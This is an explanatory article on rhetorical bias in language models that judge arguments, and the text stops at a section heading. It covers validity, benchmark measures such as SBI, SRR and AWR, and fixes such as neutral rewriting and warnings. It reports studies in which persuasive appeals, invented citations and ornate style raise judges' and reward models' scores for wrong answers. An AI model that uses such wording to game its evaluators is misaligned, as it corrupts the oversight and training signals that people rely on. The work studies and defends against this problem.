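# Neutral Rewriting and Structure-First Prompting for Language Models That Judge Arguments

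## How wording can mislead a model that judges arguments

A large language model is a program that has learned to read and write prose from very large amounts of text. People increasingly use these models to evaluate texts. They give the model a text with marking instructions and it returns a score, or they give it two texts and it picks the better one. A language model used this way is a model judge, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

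Many of the texts that model judges read are arguments, such as student essays, research papers, legal submissions, and debate speeches. An eloquent argument can still fail to establish its conclusion, and a judge that rewards the eloquence will then approve bad reasoning. Three techniques aim to prevent this. The first restates every argument in the same plain style before the judge reads it. The second makes the judge list the premises and conclusion before rating the argument. The third has the judge score persuasiveness and validity separately.

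### What model judges do and where people use them

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one text alone. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as y = LLM(I, Q, R), where I is the instructions, Q the question, R the response and y the score. Each essay needs its own call to the model, and its mark does not depend on the other essays. Graders of student work usually need that kind of mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical solutions, uses pointwise scoring because the task is to mark one solution against a rubric and a reference answer.

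In pairwise judging, the subject of *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge chooses the better of two texts. This gives the judge a point of comparison that scoring a single text lacks, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as texts are added. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which rules out the usual shortcuts for sorting a list. Ranking a hundred essays then requires comparing all 4,950 possible pairs, or 9,900 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution against favoring whichever text comes first.

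Essay graders have tried both formats. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) describe pairwise judging at their organization, No More Marking, where AI and human judges assess schoolchildren's writing by choosing between two pieces. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on a pointwise trial led by the University of Cambridge. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each marked 761 undergraduate papers from three British universities, and the researchers varied how much of the marking criteria the models saw.

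Peer review is a more cautious use. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, every main-track paper that reached full review received one clearly labeled AI review alongside its human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) counts 22,977 such papers. The system gave no scores or recommendations, so it did not judge papers in the strict sense, but it did check each one for correctness, and the decision-makers could read its findings. In October 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) still called the AAAI-26 reviews the largest deployment to date.

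Of the settings in which models judge arguments, debate is the most like ordinary argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, have one model propose and defend an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether the answer is correct. Developers could use these rulings as the reward that trains the proposing model. This would make the judge's mistakes more harmful, because approving wrong answers trains the model to produce more flawed reasoning. Elasky and colleagues also distinguish between treating a speech as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarize. A judge that slips into summarizing can't notice when a conclusion doesn't follow.

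Researchers have also studied legal disputes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives model judges opposing arguments on "hard" legal questions, on which experts are likely to disagree. These questions have no answer key, so an experimenter can see that a different presentation changed the verdict but cannot easily say which verdict was right. Showing that a judge made a definite error requires arguments whose quality is known beforehand, which can be found in logic.

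### Validity, soundness and persuasiveness

An argument offers some statements, the premises, in support of another, the conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. All three statements are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. A valid argument with true premises is sound.

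An invalid argument can consist entirely of true statements. One example is "All popes reside at the Vatican, and John Paul II resided there, so he was a pope." All three statements are true, but the premises don't rule out that he was one of the many Vatican residents who aren't pope. A judge therefore can't test validity by checking whether it agrees with the conclusion.

(Examiners use the word in another sense. For Christodoulou and Wheadon, an assessment has validity if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. That is a property of a test, while logical validity is a property of an argument.)

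Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves its audience toward its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) treats persuasion as an effect that arguers try to produce. This effect depends on the reasons given, but also on how entrenched the listeners' beliefs are, whether they trust the speaker, and which words the speaker picks. The same speech can therefore persuade one audience and not another, even though its validity is the same for both. Philosophers have long studied mismatches between persuasiveness and validity as fallacies, which are arguments that appear legitimate but are not.

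### Four texts about bus fares

Two short arguments make the difference easy to test. They share a first premise, and the second premise of each is the conclusion of the other. Each argument has a plain version and an ornate one.

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders; our city gained riders; so our city scrapped its fares. | The facts leave no room for doubt. Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. Picture the night nurse counting her coins at a freezing bus stop, and then face this: our city gained riders. A leading transport expert calls the reasoning unanswerable. Only one conclusion remains: our city scrapped its fares. |
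| Valid | Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders; our city scrapped its fares; so our city gained riders. | The facts leave no room for doubt. Every city that scrapped bus fares gained riders. Picture the night nurse counting her coins at a freezing bus stop, and then face this: our city scrapped its fares. A leading transport expert calls the reasoning unanswerable. Only one conclusion remains: our city gained riders. |

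The argument in the top row is invalid because its first premise covers only cities that scrapped their fares. A city can keep its fares and still gain riders, for example by opening a new line. If ours did that, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, and one such possible case is enough to make an argument invalid. The argument has the same form as the pope example: all A's are F, X is F, therefore X is an A. Logicians call a version of this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument in the bottom row is valid because our city belongs to the group that the first premise covers, so no such case exists.

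The first premise may well be false, which would make the valid argument unsound. Judging soundness would require ridership figures from every city that has tried free buses, but judging validity requires only the text. The correct verdicts are "invalid" for both texts in the top row and "valid" for both in the bottom row, whether or not the premise is true.

The ornate versions add a confident tone, an appeal to sympathy and an unnamed expert. The expert's approval is a new statement, and a strict reader could count it as a third premise, but the verdicts would not change. Experts can be wrong, so the invalid argument's conclusion still would not follow. And in classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, a property the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as monotonicity.

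### Rhetorical bias

Rhetorical bias occurs when a change in wording that leaves the premises and conclusion the same changes a judge's verdict on validity or correctness. This is an error rather than a matter of taste because, on the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on logical form. An argument's form is what remains when letters replace its subject matter, as in the A's and F's above. That replacement removes the nurse, the expert and the air of certainty. Two wordings with the same premises and conclusion therefore cannot differ in validity, so a judge that calls one valid and the other invalid is wrong about one of them.

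Ye and colleagues turn this into a general test. They change a response R into a new version g(R) that keeps its correctness and, as far as possible, its meaning, then run the judge on both and compare the outputs. An unbiased judge returns the same verdict each time. In one of their examples, they add an invented book citation, including a page number, to the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, which makes the statement look better without changing its correctness. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive phrases raised the scores that model judges gave to incorrect mathematical solutions.

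With the bus-fare texts, the obvious failure is a judge that rejects the invalid argument in plain wording but accepts it in ornate wording. A judge that accepts the valid argument only in plain wording, perhaps because the ornate style resembles a sales pitch, also has a rhetorical bias, in the opposite direction. In pairwise judging, the most informative comparison is between the ornate invalid text and the plain valid one, where a judge of validity should pick the plain text every time. When both texts make the same argument in different wording, neither should win, so the judge needs the option of a tie.

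The definition is less clear-cut in real texts because some changes of wording alter the argument itself. "Our city probably scrapped its fares" is a weaker conclusion than "our city scrapped its fares", so a judge may be right to treat them differently. Figures of speech can also carry content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, an entry on the study of everyday reasoning, points out that people use metaphors to support conclusions, and that an account of real-life argument has to allow for this. Anyone who removes a metaphor should therefore first check whether it contributes to the argument.

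The other difficulty is that many everyday arguments try to make their conclusion likely, not to guarantee it. Philosophers disagree about how common strict deduction is outside mathematics, but even the invalid bus-fare argument can reasonably be read as non-deductive. On that reading, ridership rose, and free buses would explain the rise, so perhaps the city scrapped its fares. This is inference to the best explanation, which doctors, scientists and courts rely on, but at face value it looks just like affirming the consequent. A judge asked how strongly the premises support the conclusion could fairly give the argument some credit, depending on how plausible the other explanations are, but a judge asked whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are could not.

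Most everyday arguments have no answer key, and reasonable judges may differ on the right score. But a judge should give the plain and ornate versions of an argument equal credit for their evidence, because the evidence is the same.

### Where each technique intervenes

In neutral rewriting, a language model restates every argument in one plain style, and the judge sees only the restatement. If the rewriting works, both invalid bus-fare texts become nearly the same three statements, without the nurse or the expert. Teachers of informal logic do something similar by hand, which they call standardizing an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this includes removing digressions and repetition and restating the content of rhetorical questions.

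Structure-first prompting gives the judge the original text but instructs it to write out the premises and the conclusion before rating the argument. This list is a reconstruction of the argument. For the ornate invalid text, it should contain the premise about cities that scrapped fares, the premise that our city gained riders, and the conclusion that our city scrapped its fares. The list makes it easy to see that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Many arguments also depend on an implicit premise, which the author relies on without stating, and the judge may have to add it to the list.

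"How good is this argument?" could mean "how convincing is it?" or "does the conclusion follow?", and a judge that gives the ornate invalid text seven out of ten may have rated how convincing it is. Asking for separate scores for persuasiveness and validity removes this ambiguity. The ornate text can then score higher than the plain one on persuasiveness, and perhaps it should, but the two should score the same on validity.

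Any of these fixes can also make the judge worse at telling good arguments from bad. If a rewriter changes the invalid text to "only cities that scrapped bus fares gained riders", the argument becomes valid, and the judge will correctly approve an argument that nobody made. A reconstruction can have the same effect by adding that statement as an implicit premise. The principle of charity, the usual advice to human analysts, encourages such changes because it favors the reading that makes an argument as credible as possible. Two separate scores may both reflect a single impression.

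A fix can also stop wording from affecting a judge's scores while making the judge worse. Suppose a judge gives the plain invalid text 3 out of 10, the ornate invalid text 6, and both valid texts 9. This judge is biased, but it at least ranks both valid texts above both invalid ones. After a fix, it gives all four texts a 7, so its scores no longer depend on wording or validity. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) call this score collapse in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, and warn that minimizing only a judge's sensitivity to style may reward it.

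## Measuring how far rhetoric sways a judge and what a fix costs

A collapsed judge that gives every text a 7 would pass a test that varies only the wording, so a useful test must also check that the score changes when the reasoning does. It needs texts that make the same argument in different styles, texts that make different arguments in the same style, and an estimate of how much scores vary at random.

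### Building the test set

The table of bus-fare texts already has the right layout for a test set. Only the style changes across a row, and only the argument changes down a column. A real test set repeats this layout for many arguments, since any single one may be unusual.

The easiest way to start is to take a short, clearly valid argument and make an invalid version by changing as little as possible. In the bus-fare texts, two clauses swap places. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses similar pairs to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In one pair about Schrödinger's cat, the only difference is that the right answer has "superposition" where the wrong one has "entanglement". One reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

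Liu and colleagues put each answer into three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses this grid of nine pairings. With two styles there are four:

| | Invalid, plain | Invalid, ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plain | Same style | Style favors the wrong text |
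| Valid, ornate | Style favors the right text | Same style |

A judge that likes ornament will do well in the bottom-left cell and badly in the top-right one. A judge that distrusts ornament will do the reverse, so a test needs both cells. (Liu and colleagues produced their short answers by having a model summarize the detailed ones. That is risky with arguments, because a summary can drop a premise.)

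The closest existing material for everyday arguments comes from *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025). The study used language models to add emotion to short fallacious arguments written by people, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The models either added a sentence of imagery or storytelling or replaced individual words. The rewrites had more emotional appeal in 94% of cases and kept the original fallacy in 89%. A test of style should exclude the other 11%, because their reasoning changed too. The study tested human readers, whose scores for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5% in relative terms. The same texts could test model judges, but they would need to be paired with valid arguments, since a judge that rejects everything would get all the fallacious ones right.

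The answer key should be based on the arguments' logic rather than an audience's opinion. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people and language models debated British politics. The nine model configurations took the top nine places in the subjective ranking, but several lost their places in the logic-based ranking, where the human debaters were much more competitive.

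A pairwise judge also needs pairs that make the same argument in two styles, for which the right verdict is a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used pairs of this kind to compare Markdown with plain prose, and calculated a signed bias score:

b = P(judge prefers Markdown) − P(judge prefers plain prose)

The score b runs from −1 to 1, and the five judges ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also included pairs in which one answer had been cut short. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so content still affected their choices. A b of zero is ambiguous, because a judge can get it either by always declaring a tie or by picking each style half the time. The share of ties distinguishes the two cases.

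### Why the test needs a paraphrase

Suppose the invalid bus-fare argument gets 5 in plain wording and 8 in ornate wording. Some of the three-point difference may come from changes other than the added ornament, because a language model that embellishes a text also tends to correct its spelling, smooth its grammar and change its length. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score that model reviewers gave a set of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model polished the papers at a ratio of 40% while preserving their content.

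The remedy is to have the same model paraphrase the plain text without making it more ornate, and to score that paraphrase too. If the paraphrase gets 6, rewording explains one of the three points and ornament explains about two.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, avoid comparing an original with a rewrite at all. For an ornate text y, their method would have a model rewrite it plainly, then rewrite the plain version ornately, and compare the two rewrites:

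effect of ornament = R(Re(Re(y, plain), ornate)) − R(Re(y, plain))

Here R is the score and Re(y, s) is a rewrite of y in style s. If the model fixes typos whenever it rewrites, neither text has any, so typos can't explain the difference in score. Reber and colleagues developed this method for attributes such as sentiment and helpfulness. They prove that it gives the right answer on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the score whatever the style. Rhetoric could easily violate the first condition, because a model may invent a supporting fact when asked to embellish an argument and is probably less likely to do so when asked to write plainly.

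### Repeat disagreement

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same text. Repeat disagreement is the rate at which this happens. There is no reason to blame a change of wording unless it alters verdicts more often than a rerun does. The before-and-after comparison that Ye and colleagues use should therefore average scores over repeated runs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) writes the condition that rewording leaves the average score unchanged as E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)], where x is the text, s the score, T the rewording and E the expected value.

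Much of the disagreement comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

A judge can disagree with itself across runs even at temperature 0. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at that setting and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of pairs of runs disagreed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The main judge's verdict never changed on most items, but on those where it did, about 40% of pairs disagreed. These items are the close calls, where a small effect of style is also most likely to change the verdict.

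Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports a flip rate of 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges at temperature 1. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari defines it as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same data. If two runs out of ten differ from the other eight, the flip rate is 20% by Yagubyan's definition and 36% by Ayyagari's, because 16 of the 45 pairs disagree.

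Ayyagari and Yagubyan also differ on how many runs are enough. Ayyagari recommends at least five. Yagubyan needed 11 on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. The answers in Yagubyan's study were deliberately close in quality, so clear-cut arguments should need fewer runs.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, combine reruns and rewordings in one design. The judge sees each item four times, twice in one wording and twice in another, and they calculate:

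effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on identical wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions and left the texts alone, but the same design works for style if the judge rates the plain text twice and the ornate text twice. Their results also show that subtracting a judge's agreement across wordings from its agreement on identical wording can mislead. When the task was to rate summaries from 1 to 5, one DeepSeek judge agreed with itself 63.0% of the time on identical wording and 62.8% of the time across wordings. Rewording seems to have had almost no effect, but only because the judge's ratings already varied so much on identical wording. A small Llama judge agreed with itself every time on identical wording and 66.8% of the time across wordings, so it looks far more sensitive even though its ratings were steadier overall. For this reason, Bellibatlu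 and colleagues don't interpret the result when a judge's agreement with itself is below 90%.

Among the judges that met this standard, rewording the instructions lowered agreement on the summary task by an average of 18 percentage points. Tests of style's effect should therefore keep the wording of the instructions identical.

Random disagreement distorts averages less. In Ayyagari's tests, the main judge picked the same top models in all ten runs, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out when the calculation keeps each error's sign.

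### Three measures: style, substance and the conflict between them

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleBench, a benchmark that tests judges on research ideas and summarizes the results in three numbers. In the formulas below, J(x) is the judge's score for text x.

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how far scores move when the style changes and the idea doesn't. For a given style, the printed formula amounts to:

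SBI = average of | (J(styled) − J(plain)) − (J(paraphrase) − J(plain)) |

The average runs over all the ideas and over five scoring dimensions: novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. Lower is better. The formula looks like the shift due to style minus the shift due to rewording, but J(plain) cancels, which leaves:

SBI = average of | J(styled) − J(paraphrase) |

The plain version therefore has no effect on the index, which compares only the styled version with the paraphrase. That comparison is reasonable in one respect, since both texts have been through a rewriter, as Reber and colleagues recommend. But the paraphrase keeps the tone of the original, and an idea taken from a published paper may already contain some promotional language. If a judge gives the plain version 5 and both the paraphrase and the styled version 8, the SBI is zero, even though the judge may be awarding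 three points for presentation. This matters for neutral rewriting because the judge will see the plain version. A better index for that purpose would take the average distance from the plain text to the styled one and subtract the average distance from the plain text to a paraphrase of it.

The index also ignores direction, so random errors add up instead of canceling. A judge with no style bias whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of s will have an SBI of about 1.13s, assuming normally distributed errors. A standard deviation of half a point therefore gives an SBI of about 0.56. Scoring the same paraphrase twice and applying the formula to the two scores would show how much of an SBI is noise, but Ji and colleagues don't report this.

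The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the better idea gets the higher score:

SRR = (number of pairs with J(better) > J(worse)) / (number of pairs)

Some of the pairs compare a version with added substance to the plain version, and others compare the plain version to one with its support removed or its logic damaged. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) uses the same formula for pairs that compare a strong idea in plain wording to a weak idea in persuasive wording. Higher is better for both rates.

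Both rates count a tie as a failure. A judge that guesses at random and never gives ties averages 0.5 on each. A judge that gives every text the same score gets 0 on both rates, but its SBI is also 0, which is the best possible score on that measure.

AWR covers only the top-right cell of the grid. It has no pairs in which the better idea is written in ornate prose, so it can't detect a judge that scores ornate prose lower regardless of the idea.

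### What SciStyleBench found

Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had a language model write 15 variants of each. The variants fall into four groups:

- three reference versions: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version
- five that change only the style: verbose, visionary, overconfident, focused on novelty, or focused on applications
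- three that change the substance: "hollow", "flawed" and "enriched"
- four that combine these changes, such as a flawed idea in confident language

Human annotators checked a sample and found that most of the style-only rewrites preserved the idea.

Each judge scored the variants in three settings: with no background reading, with literature from the idea's general field, and with literature retrieved for that particular idea. There were 9,000 texts per setting, or 27,000 in all. Four of the six judges were general-purpose models and two specialized in scientific reviewing. Five have 27 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

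The study compared four ways of judging. In direct judging, the model simply scored the text. In style-aware chain-of-thought prompting, it first considered how style might be influencing it. In the other two, it received a note with the text that named the style, said how far it departed from neutral and advised on how to avoid being swayed. Either a general language model or a specially trained "style extractor" wrote this note. The averages for the four general-purpose judges across the three settings were:

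| Method | SBI (lower is better) | SRR (higher is better) | AWR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Style-aware chain-of-thought | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style notes from a general model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style notes from the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Direct judging picked the better idea about half the time. Because ties count as failures, this doesn't necessarily mean that the judges were guessing, but it is a poor result. Asking them to think about style hardly helped. The trained extractor helped a lot, though mainly by making the judges better at recognizing substance. Its effect on the SBI was small, and the average hides a split between the judges:

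| Judge | SBI, direct → extractor | SRR, direct → extractor | AWR, direct → extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |

For the two larger judges, the extractor made scores more sensitive to style, as the SBI measures it. Someone using a larger model mainly for consistent scores across styles might reasonably prefer direct judging, while someone who wants to pick out the better idea would use the extractor.

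The extractor labels style but doesn't rewrite the text, so the judge still reads the original, including its rhetoric, with the note beside it. These results are therefore evidence about warning a judge and don't show whether neutral rewriting would work.

The extractor might also help less on other texts. Ji and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs so that a judge reading its notes would score like a judge reading ideal notes, and it learned the benchmark's own categories of style. Campaign speeches and advertisements use other kinds of rhetoric. The paper doesn't say whether a note could identify a text as one of the hollow or flawed variants. If it could, some of the gain came from notes that revealed the answer to the judge.

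The notes from the general model led to overcorrection. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, they raised the AWR from 0.90 to 1.00, but the SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and the SBI doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. The judge probably began to mark down anything that looked showy. This gets every AWR pair right, because the showy text is always the weaker one, but it doesn't help the judge compare ideas on their merits. On the bus-fare texts, such a judge could prefer the plain invalid argument to the ornate valid one.

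The "standard errors" the paper prints for SRR and AWR match p(1 − p)/100, which is the variance of a rate p measured on 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.05 for a rate near one half, so small differences between individual results may be chance. The SBI is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't state the scale of the scores, and because it includes clarity, the dimension that style affected most, on which a verbose rewrite may deserve a lower mark.

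Style affected which ideas ranked highest. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the results with the plain ranking, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed.

The method applies to everyday arguments better than the numbers do. Research ideas don't have to be valid or invalid, and the SRR mixes three kinds of difference in quality, of which only the one between the plain and flawed versions resembles a test of reasoning. A judge could do well by noticing missing detail and still approve the bus-fare fallacy, which is as detailed as its valid partner.

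### Score collapse

OpenReviewer, one of the two specialized reviewers, shows that a judge can do well on a style-only test without favoring better ideas. With general literature from the field as background, its SBI was 0.078, by far the best direct result in that setting. But its SRR and AWR were both 0.000, meaning it never gave the better idea a higher score. Together with the tiny SBI, this suggests that it gave nearly everything the same score. Ji and colleagues interpret this as score collapse.

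The extractor didn't fix this, leaving the SRR at 0.02 and the AWR at 0.03. It did much better when the background literature matched the idea, with an SRR of 0.56 and an AWR of 0.74. Because the same judge can fail in one setting and work tolerably in another, the check has to use the same prompt and background material as the real task.

A low SRR alone doesn't prove collapse. Without any background, Llama-3.1-8B had an SRR of 0.02 but an SBI of 1.354, which means its scores moved a great deal but not toward the better ideas.

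Milder crowding of scores is common. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tested judges on research-level mathematics, two Qwen judges put most solutions near 10 out of 10, while two other judges used much more of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found so many ties on a five-point scale that one 20-billion-parameter judge scored the preferred answer strictly higher only 16.9% of the time. Some of the crowding has nothing to do with the texts, since models tend to favor particular numbers whatever they are scoring, as Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn report in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026).

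Judges can also score weak essays too high and strong ones too low. On Brazil's national school exam, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because regression to the mean inflates them. Still, adding or subtracting a constant can't correct an error that varies with essay quality.

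A histogram of a judge's scores before and after a fix will reveal a full collapse. A partial one is easier to miss.

### The bus-fare texts before and after a fix

Suppose a judge scores the four bus-fare texts out of 10, and someone then applies a fix. These scores are invented:

| | Plain, before | Ornate, before | Plain, after | Ornate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Invalid | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

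Before the fix, ornament adds one point to the valid argument's score and three to the invalid one's, an average of two. Afterward it adds nothing. In the hardest comparison, the plain valid text ties the ornate invalid one 8–8 before the fix and beats it 7–6 afterward. The plain valid text beats the plain invalid one both times. On these figures, the style effect disappears, the AWR rises from 0 to 1 and the SRR stays at 1, so the fix seems to have had no downside.

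But the gap between the plain texts has shrunk from three points to one. The SRR doesn't reflect this because it depends only on which score is higher. The gap between the ornate texts is still one point, so only the plainly written arguments are now harder to tell apart by score. Someone who mostly grades plain prose would accept this loss to guard against a problem they rarely have.

How much the smaller gap matters depends on repeat disagreement. If each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, two texts whose average scores differ by three points will be ranked in the wrong order about 2% of the time, compared with about 24% if they differ by one point. Some evaluators therefore ignore small gaps. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that generates arguments and has a model compare them, declares a winner only if the overall scores differ by more than half a point. This margin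 filters out some noise, but if a fix has compressed the scores, it can also turn real differences into ties.

A fix that narrows the gap between the scores of valid and invalid texts may also reduce the noise in those scores. If the gap falls from three points to one, and the standard deviation of repeated scores falls from one point to a third of a point, the smaller gap is as reliable as the larger one was. The gap divided by the standard deviation is therefore the figure to compare before and after a fix.

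## Telling the judge to ignore rhetoric

The simplest way to make a judge less sensitive to rhetoric is to instruct it to ignore rhetoric. This needs no extra call to the model, and the judge still reads the original text, so no rewriter can alter the argument. Neutral rewriting and structure-first prompting take more computation and can go wrong in more ways, so they are only worth using if they beat this baseline. Results vary across studies on how well the instruction works, partly because the studies tested different judges and different kinds of rhetoric.

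### Seven appeals added to wrong solutions

Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored these from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence that made one of seven kinds of appeal. The judges could reply only with a number.

The main results cover four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), which makes 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each appeal:

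| Appeal | What it invokes | Combinations where the score rose | Average rise in those combinations | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's supposed past verdicts | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The effort the author made for the judge | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical model | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
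| Flattery | The judge's insight | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | The share of people who agree | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author's difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

The fourth column shows the averages that Hwang and colleagues report, which count only the combinations where the score rose. The last column averages all the changes in their results and shows that appeals to majority opinion and pity lowered scores on average. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark. Its changes averaged −0.7% and ranged from −6.5%, for a majority appeal, to +4.2%, for a reciprocity appeal. Small models varied far more. On one benchmark, a one-billion-parameter Llama model raised its scores by 53% when an expert had supposedly approved the solution, while a three-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its scores by 17% in response to an appeal to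 pity.

Lowering a score because of an appeal is also rhetorical bias. Every solution in the study was wrong, so the lower scores were closer to the truth, but the study can't show how often the same reaction would lower the score of a correct solution. Some of the drops may be reasonable, because in the pity sentences the author concedes that the solution may have flaws, and a judge can fairly believe that.

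Even the strongest appeal raised the four main judges' scores by only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Without any appeal, GPT-4o already scored the wrong solutions between 2.6 and 3.3 on average, though its instructions also asked it to reward clarity and completeness, which a wrong solution can have. Combining appeals had a larger effect. On the smaller of the two Qwen judges, neither consistency nor identity alone raised scores by more than 3.4% on any benchmark, but together they raised them by 6% to 11%. Persuasive writing usually combines several appeals, as the ornate bus-fare texts do, so tests of one sentence at a time probably understate the problem.

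### Does the instruction work?

Hwang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judge to ignore attempts to persuade it and grade only the quality of the solution. This reduced the effect of some appeals, including consistency and pity, but not of others, including identity and reciprocity. The second, chain-of-thought prompting, tended to increase the effect. Hwang and colleagues explain that the judge often included the persuasive language in its justification for the score.

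These results come from one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, on one benchmark, where the appeals had little effect even without the instruction. None raised the average score by more than 0.06 points, and the two that the instruction failed to counter had each added about 0.02. With effects that small, it is hard to tell whether a remedy works, so the results are weak evidence that prompting can't solve the problem, though they are often read that way.

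Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested a warning on newer judges and stronger cues. They paired a correct answer with a wrong one and had a language model make the wrong one more impressive, for example by adding invented citations, and the correct one less so. The warning named the cue, explained why it proves nothing and, for cues such as citations, told the judge not to penalize an answer for lacking them. Each figure below is the percentage of 500 pairs or questions on which the judge chose the correct answer, without and with the warning:

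| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Emotional tone | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 → 96.8 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 95.8 |
| Formatting | 97.6 → 96.8 | 95.2 → 94.6 | 91.2 → 90.8 |

A one-paragraph warning that named the cue produced large gains on invented authority. The instructions without the warning had already told the judge to avoid bias and be objective, so general advice of that kind evidently isn't enough.

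Giving the warning before the judge reached a verdict also helped. Yin and colleagues tried a second method in which the judge reviewed its first verdict for bias and then decided again. Of the 106 authority pairs Claude had judged wrongly, the warning fixed 62 and the review only 28. In a typical failure, the reviewing model correctly identified a citation as worthless and the claim as false, but found no bias because it attributed the judge's choice to the answer's relevance to the question. The review did better than the warning on formatting, where it improved all three judges, but it requires two more calls per verdict.

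As in SciStyleBench's Adversarial Win Rate, however, the impressive answer was always the wrong one, so some of the gain could be overcorrection.

*Style Over Substance*, a study of safety judges (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026), also found that an instruction to disregard tone was highly effective on one model.

### What a strict instruction costs

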